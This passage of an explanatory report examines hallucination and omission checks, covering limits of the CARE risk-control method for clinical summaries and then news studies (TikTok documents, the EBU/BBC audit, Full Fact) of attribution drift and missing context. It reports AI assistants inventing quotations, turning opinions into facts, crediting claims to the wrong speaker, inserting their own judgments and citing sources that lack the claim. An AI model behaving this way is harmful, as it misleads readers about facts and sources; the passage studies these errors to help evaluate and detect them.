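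To see how often this happens, two clinicians labeled 46 of the documents. For omissions from hospital notes, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.85, respectively). For consultations, both scores were lower, at 0.66 and 0.72. CARE's thresholds missed 6.7% of the consultation omissions that one clinician had labeled but 21.0% of the other's, which is above the target. These figures are rough because there were only 15 consultations, but they show that whether the thresholds meet the target can depend on which doctor labels the omissions.

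GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same company and may miss the same errors. When the researchers deliberately removed labels for hallucinations that GPT-5-mini had rated as well supported, the hallucination risk in the private discharge records rose to 27%. A hospital can avoid this problem by having its own clinicians label the calibration documents. With 50 to 100 labeled documents, CARE would work almost as efficiently as in the main experiments, but labeling long records would take many hours.

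The guarantee also applies only to the average across patients, not to any particular patient or group. If 90% of patients have a 10% risk of an unflagged hallucination and the other 10% have a 60% risk, the average risk is 15%. The second group might be people who speak through an interpreter or have unusually complicated histories. The averages across consultations already hide large differences. CARE missed no omissions in most consultations, but it missed at least half the omissions in about one in 20.

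The calibration documents have to resemble the ones that CARE will check later. When the researchers calibrated it on the shorter private discharge records and tested it on the longer ones, the hallucination risk rose to 17.5%. The omission thresholds held up better. When the researchers applied them to a different collection, only one of 20 tests exceeded the target, at 15.5%. CARE usually misses well under 15% of omissions, so it has some margin when conditions change, but the guarantee no longer applies after such a transfer.

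A software update, like a new kind of patient, can make the alarm thresholds invalid. The theory assumes that the scoring model stays fixed (*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, 2026). If a vendor replaces that model, the hospital has to rescore its calibration documents and choose new thresholds. If the vendor replaces the model that writes the summaries, the hospital also needs new labels, and the amount of checking may change considerably. After recalibration, CARE flagged 14% of the sentences in Llama's consultation summaries as possible hallucinations, but 62% of those in GPT-5's.

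## Errors of attribution, opinion and context in news text

A medical consultation usually has two speakers, but a news story may quote a minister, a company, a judge and a protester who all disagree. A faithful summary or answer has to preserve who said what, in which words and with how much certainty, and include enough context for the reader to judge the claims.

### How a claim loses its speaker

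Suppose an article contains the sentence "The senator said the app is a threat." These are invented examples of how a model might report it:

| Generated text | Effect |
|---|---|
| The senator called the app a threat. | The meaning is the same. |
| The app is a threat. | An opinion becomes a fact. |
| The app is seen as a threat. | The reader can't tell who sees it that way. |
| The senator pointed out that the app is a threat. | The senator is still there, but "pointed out" implies that the claim is true. |
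| The newspaper called the app a threat. | The newspaper appears to hold the senator's opinion. |

*Attribution drift* is the turning of someone's claim into a statement of fact, as when a senator's claim that an app is a threat becomes "The app is a threat". It differs from hardened uncertainty because the senator may have been completely certain. Without the attribution, the reader loses the chance to ask what the senator knows or stands to gain, and whether the company disagrees.

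Counting shared words doesn't detect the missing attribution. All five words of "The app is a threat" appear in the original sentence, so the precision is 1. An entailment check should do better, because a senator can say something that isn't true. But if the program splits the article into atomic facts and drops "the senator said", the article will seem to support the bare claim. The program may also find an opinion column in the same collection that calls the app a threat, and count it as support.

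### Three tools and 300 documents about TikTok

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) looked for such errors in a task that a reporter might give an AI tool. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for testimony from one court case, with page numbers.

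The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, although ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12 (30%). The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

The article is inconsistent about which of ChatGPT and Gemini gave ten responses and which gave 15. The methods section gives ten for ChatGPT, which fits its document limit, but the results section reports errors in 6 of 15 responses for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. Either way, 40% of each tool's responses contained errors. The methods section is probably right. Faulty responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. If Gemini had six faulty responses and ChatGPT four, there were 36 hallucinations in total, and the five that the researchers rated "alarming" make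 up 14% of them, as the article states. With the numbers swapped, they would make up 16%.

The researchers had planned to sort the errors into existing categories, such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but nearly all ended up under "miscellaneous". Most followed one of two patterns. In the first, a tool described a document in ways the text didn't support, for example by saying that an article was "written for a general audience". The second was attribution drift. In one case, a tool turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers.

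Hagar and colleagues conclude that the models invented interpretations rather than facts, which seems too strong because several of the hallucinations contained made-up quotations. ChatGPT also presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited didn't mention. But about a third of the hallucinations were mild, and a reporter might not care that a tool had guessed an article's intended audience.

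Only one journalist annotated the responses, so we can't know whether another would have marked the same sentences. The sample is also small, so NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance. Half of the faulty responses from the other two tools came from a single question, which asked them to compare a Supreme Court ruling with a *Washington Post* article. The study is therefore better evidence that these errors occur than of their frequency.

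### How journalists rated 2,709 answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a much larger study from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), used journalists as raters. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Some broadcasters also asked about local news, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers.

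The main results cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The 271 journalists rated a problem as significant if, for example, an inaccuracy could materially mislead a reader. The last column also includes minor problems. Its figures, except the 81%, are calculated from the published counts.

| What the journalists checked | Significant problem | Any problem |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% | 56% |
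| Are the facts and quotations accurate? | 20% | at least 48% |
| Is there enough context for a non-expert? | 14% | 45% |
| Do direct quotations match the cited source? (1,053 answers) | 12% | 40% |
| Is it clear what is opinion and what is fact? | 6% | 24% |
| Does the answer add opinions that seem to be the broadcaster's? (2,221 answers) | 6% | 20% |
| All of the above | 45% | 81% |

The 45% includes problems other than hallucination. Failing to link to any source counted as a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link. Excluding Gemini would lower the share of answers with significant sourcing problems from 31% to 18%. The journalists also judged accuracy by the facts on the day of the answer, not only by the cited source. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, but they could have copied this faithfully from an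 old article.

The wording of the questions may also have caused some errors. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to CBC News" while linking to someone else's article or to nothing. Journalists noted such unverifiable claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster would probably see fewer of these claims.

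The raters were journalists at the organizations whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU wants tighter control over that use, so the raters had a reason to be strict. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, which makes the comparison between assistants fairer, but they could still have been strict with all of them. Project teams then checked every problem rated significant. This could remove unjustified complaints, but it was less likely to reveal errors the raters had missed.

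### Checking quotations

Readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's exact words. When Perplexity explained a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, it changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Two other quotations in the same answer appear to be invented. In another answer, it quoted a statement that the criteria for joining the EU "remain unmet" by Türkiye, but the European Parliament had said that the criteria "are not up for negotiation".

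The simplest automatic check searches the cited source for the exact words between the quotation marks. The table shows how this search would perform on four of the EBU's cases and one invented case.

| Quotation | Search result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini quotes a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which isn't in its source. | Not found | Correct alarm |
| Perplexity changes "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". | Not found | Correct alarm |
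| ChatGPT credits President Zelensky with a minister's description of a deal as "balanced and fair". | Found | Missed error |
| Perplexity copies someone's words without quotation marks. | Nothing to search for | Missed error |
| An answer in English accurately translates a German quotation (invented). | Not found | False alarm |

To catch a quote attributed to the wrong speaker, the program would also have to identify who says the words in the source and compare the names. Translated quotes are harder to check because many wordings can be correct. An exact search also doesn't measure how serious a change is. Gemini put a French radio joke into the present tense and added "non, non", and a search would flag this just as it would the altered statement about Türkiye.

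The search is more reliable in the omission pipeline by Fox and colleagues, where a model quotes from the note it is checking. Nothing is translated, and the model is told to copy the words exactly.

### Opinions with no owner, or the wrong one

Attribution drift also appeared in the broadcasters' study. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", but its source was an interview with a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra. It also presented the White House's account of how President Trump had calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had rejected that account.

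Other answers named the broadcaster instead of the real speaker. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, and Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with climate researcher Clair Barnes's finding about forest fires. A program that checks only whether each opinion is attributed to a named source would pass both answers.

Perplexity treated missing coverage as a denial. It found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one. A clinical note would contain the same error if it recorded "no fever" because nobody had mentioned a fever.

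Assistants also added their own opinions. ChatGPT described Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Such additions are easier to look for than attribution drift because a checker can search the source for the judgment. But the checker must accept paraphrases, and whether "flawed" fairly paraphrases a critical article is partly a matter of opinion.

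The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, has separate categories for opinions without a clear label, opinions credited to the wrong person and judgments added by the assistant. These would have suited many of the errors that Hagar and colleagues had to file under "miscellaneous". They could also serve as narrow questions for an LLM judge, like the ones that Gupta and colleagues wrote for misplaced content in clinical notes. For each claim, the judge could answer:

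1. Who makes this claim in the source?
2. Whom does the generated text name as the speaker?
3. Does the generated text present the claim as more certain or more widely shared than the source does?

For "The app is a threat", the answers would be "the senator", "nobody" and "yes". Neither Hagar and colleagues nor the EBU tested an automatic check like this, so their work gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The check would probably raise some false alarms on ordinary facts attributed to a speaker. If a police officer says that a road is closed, few editors would object to "The road is closed" without attribution.

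Requiring citations is another possible remedy. Hagar and colleagues recommend tools that link every claim to a source passage and reject claims they can't trace. NotebookLM cites its sources and had the fewest faulty responses, but the researchers compared complete products, so they can't attribute the difference to its citations. A citation also doesn't replace attribution in the text. If "The app is a threat" links to the article that quotes the senator, the reader still has to open the article to find out whose opinion it is.

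Few readers will do that for every claim. The journalists reported that thoroughly checking a single answer could take hours, partly because many of the linked pages didn't contain the information. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these links "ceremonial citations".

### True statements that mislead

An answer can also mislead by leaving out a fact that changes the meaning of the others. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or 11%. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 of them. They found an effect in 25 of the 29, or 86%. Because 25 and 219 both appear in the source, checking only that the numbers match would miss the error.

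Listing the source's facts could reveal this omission, because the list would probably include the 29 investigated events. It could also reveal what was missing from a Copilot answer that drew on a report of a radio debate but mentioned only one of the two opposing views. In both cases, the article that the assistant cited contained the missing information.

Some omitted facts don't appear in the cited articles. When asked about the salvage of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, Copilot didn't mention that a diver had died during the work almost a month earlier, causing a long delay. If none of the articles it retrieved mentioned the death, comparing the answer with those articles wouldn't reveal the omission. A clinic decides which transcript or record a note must reflect, but a chatbot that searches the web chooses its own sources. A checker would therefore have to do its own search and decide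 which results the answer should have used.

### Newer systems and newsroom benchmarks

Both studies tested systems that are now out of date. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in the broadcasters' study and on GPT-5 in the TikTok study. The assistants were already showing signs of improvement in 2025. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Easier questions may explain part of this, since the second round was less likely to include fast-moving stories. But the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions of them in the second, which should have made improvement harder.

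More recent tests mostly measure whether chatbots give false or outdated information. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims about the news, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 chatbot answers about the US midterm elections. These results don't show how often a chatbot removes the speaker from a claim, because a chatbot could avoid every false claim and still present a candidate's opinions as facts.

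The fact-checking charity Full Fact covers attribution and context more directly in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, published in October 2026. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For 22 questions, they then compared the responses with answers they had prepared. One of the five criteria, transparency, covers whether a chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.

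Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found that the chatbots did not always attribute claims clearly. Several also presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Omitting a qualifier such as "in England" can mislead readers about what they are entitled to. Asking every day can also reveal answers that change overnight. The broadcasters' study could not detect such changes because it collected each answer only once.

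Full Fact's fact checkers annotated the responses by hand, as the journalists did in 2025. The EBU acknowledges that its method relies heavily on human reviewers and would need further development to become a regular benchmark.

Researchers tested the early automatic checkers SummaC and QAFactEval on news summaries, but the overall results combine many kinds of error, so a checker with a good result may still miss a summary that leaves out who made a statement. The summaries were also usually based on one article, whereas a chatbot's answer may combine several articles that disagree.

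*Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a workshop where 23 journalists discussed what a news benchmark should contain. The six tasks they chose were extracting information, searching by meaning, summarizing, converting content to other forms, background research and fact-checking. They found it hard to design one test for newsrooms that work in very different ways. Sharing realistic examples is also difficult because a reporter's documents may be confidential.

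CJR therefore recommends that newsrooms also write their own "fail tests", based on the mistakes that matter most to them. A newsroom worried about attribution drift could collect 50 quoted opinions from its archive, ask a tool to summarize the articles, and count how many opinions the summaries attribute to the right speaker. This would test a tool before staff adopt it, but wouldn't catch errors in individual articles afterward.

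### Why editors disagree about missing context

Clinicians disagree about omissions too, but many of their notes have a set place for facts such as allergies. News has no standard form that lists the context every story needs. Under the EBU's guide, context should be "at the right level of detail", so the editor decides how much to include.

The share of answers with a significant context problem ranged from 4% to 24% across the 23 sets of ratings, although all the broadcasters used the same 30 questions. The assistants' answers differed between languages, which probably explains some of the variation, but the EBU thinks that differences in how journalists interpreted the criteria also contributed. Journalists chose "don't know" for only 27 of the 2,709 answers.

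The right context also depends on who is asking. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, the answer was that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that the main target was the European Union. The EBU presents these answers as different facts for different users, and they can't both be right about the main target. But a Belgian editor could reasonably lead with European tariffs and leave Canada for later. Whether that omits something important depends on who the readers are and what they already know.

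Missing viewpoints are even harder to define. Leaving out one side of a two-person debate is a clear omission, but a story about climate change doesn't need someone who denies it in every paragraph. The EBU's guide warns against both omitting important opinions and giving opposing opinions equal weight when they don't deserve it. A program that listed every opinion in the source and flagged each one the story left out would encourage the second mistake.

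The length of an answer also affects whether it gives enough context. Copilot gave the shortest answers and had significant context problems in 23% of them, compared with about 10–13% for the other assistants. A short answer is enough for "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?", but not for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers to the World Cup question and 40% of answers to the Orbán question.

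An omission is easier to check once an editor has decided what the answer must include. For a question about voting rules in the United Kingdom, a checklist could require the answer to state which nations the rules cover. A checklist written by a model may be of little use, as it was in the tests by DeLucia and colleagues. Editors could write checklists for a fixed set of questions like Full Fact's, but not for every question a reader might ask, and they would have to revise the checklists whenever the story changed.
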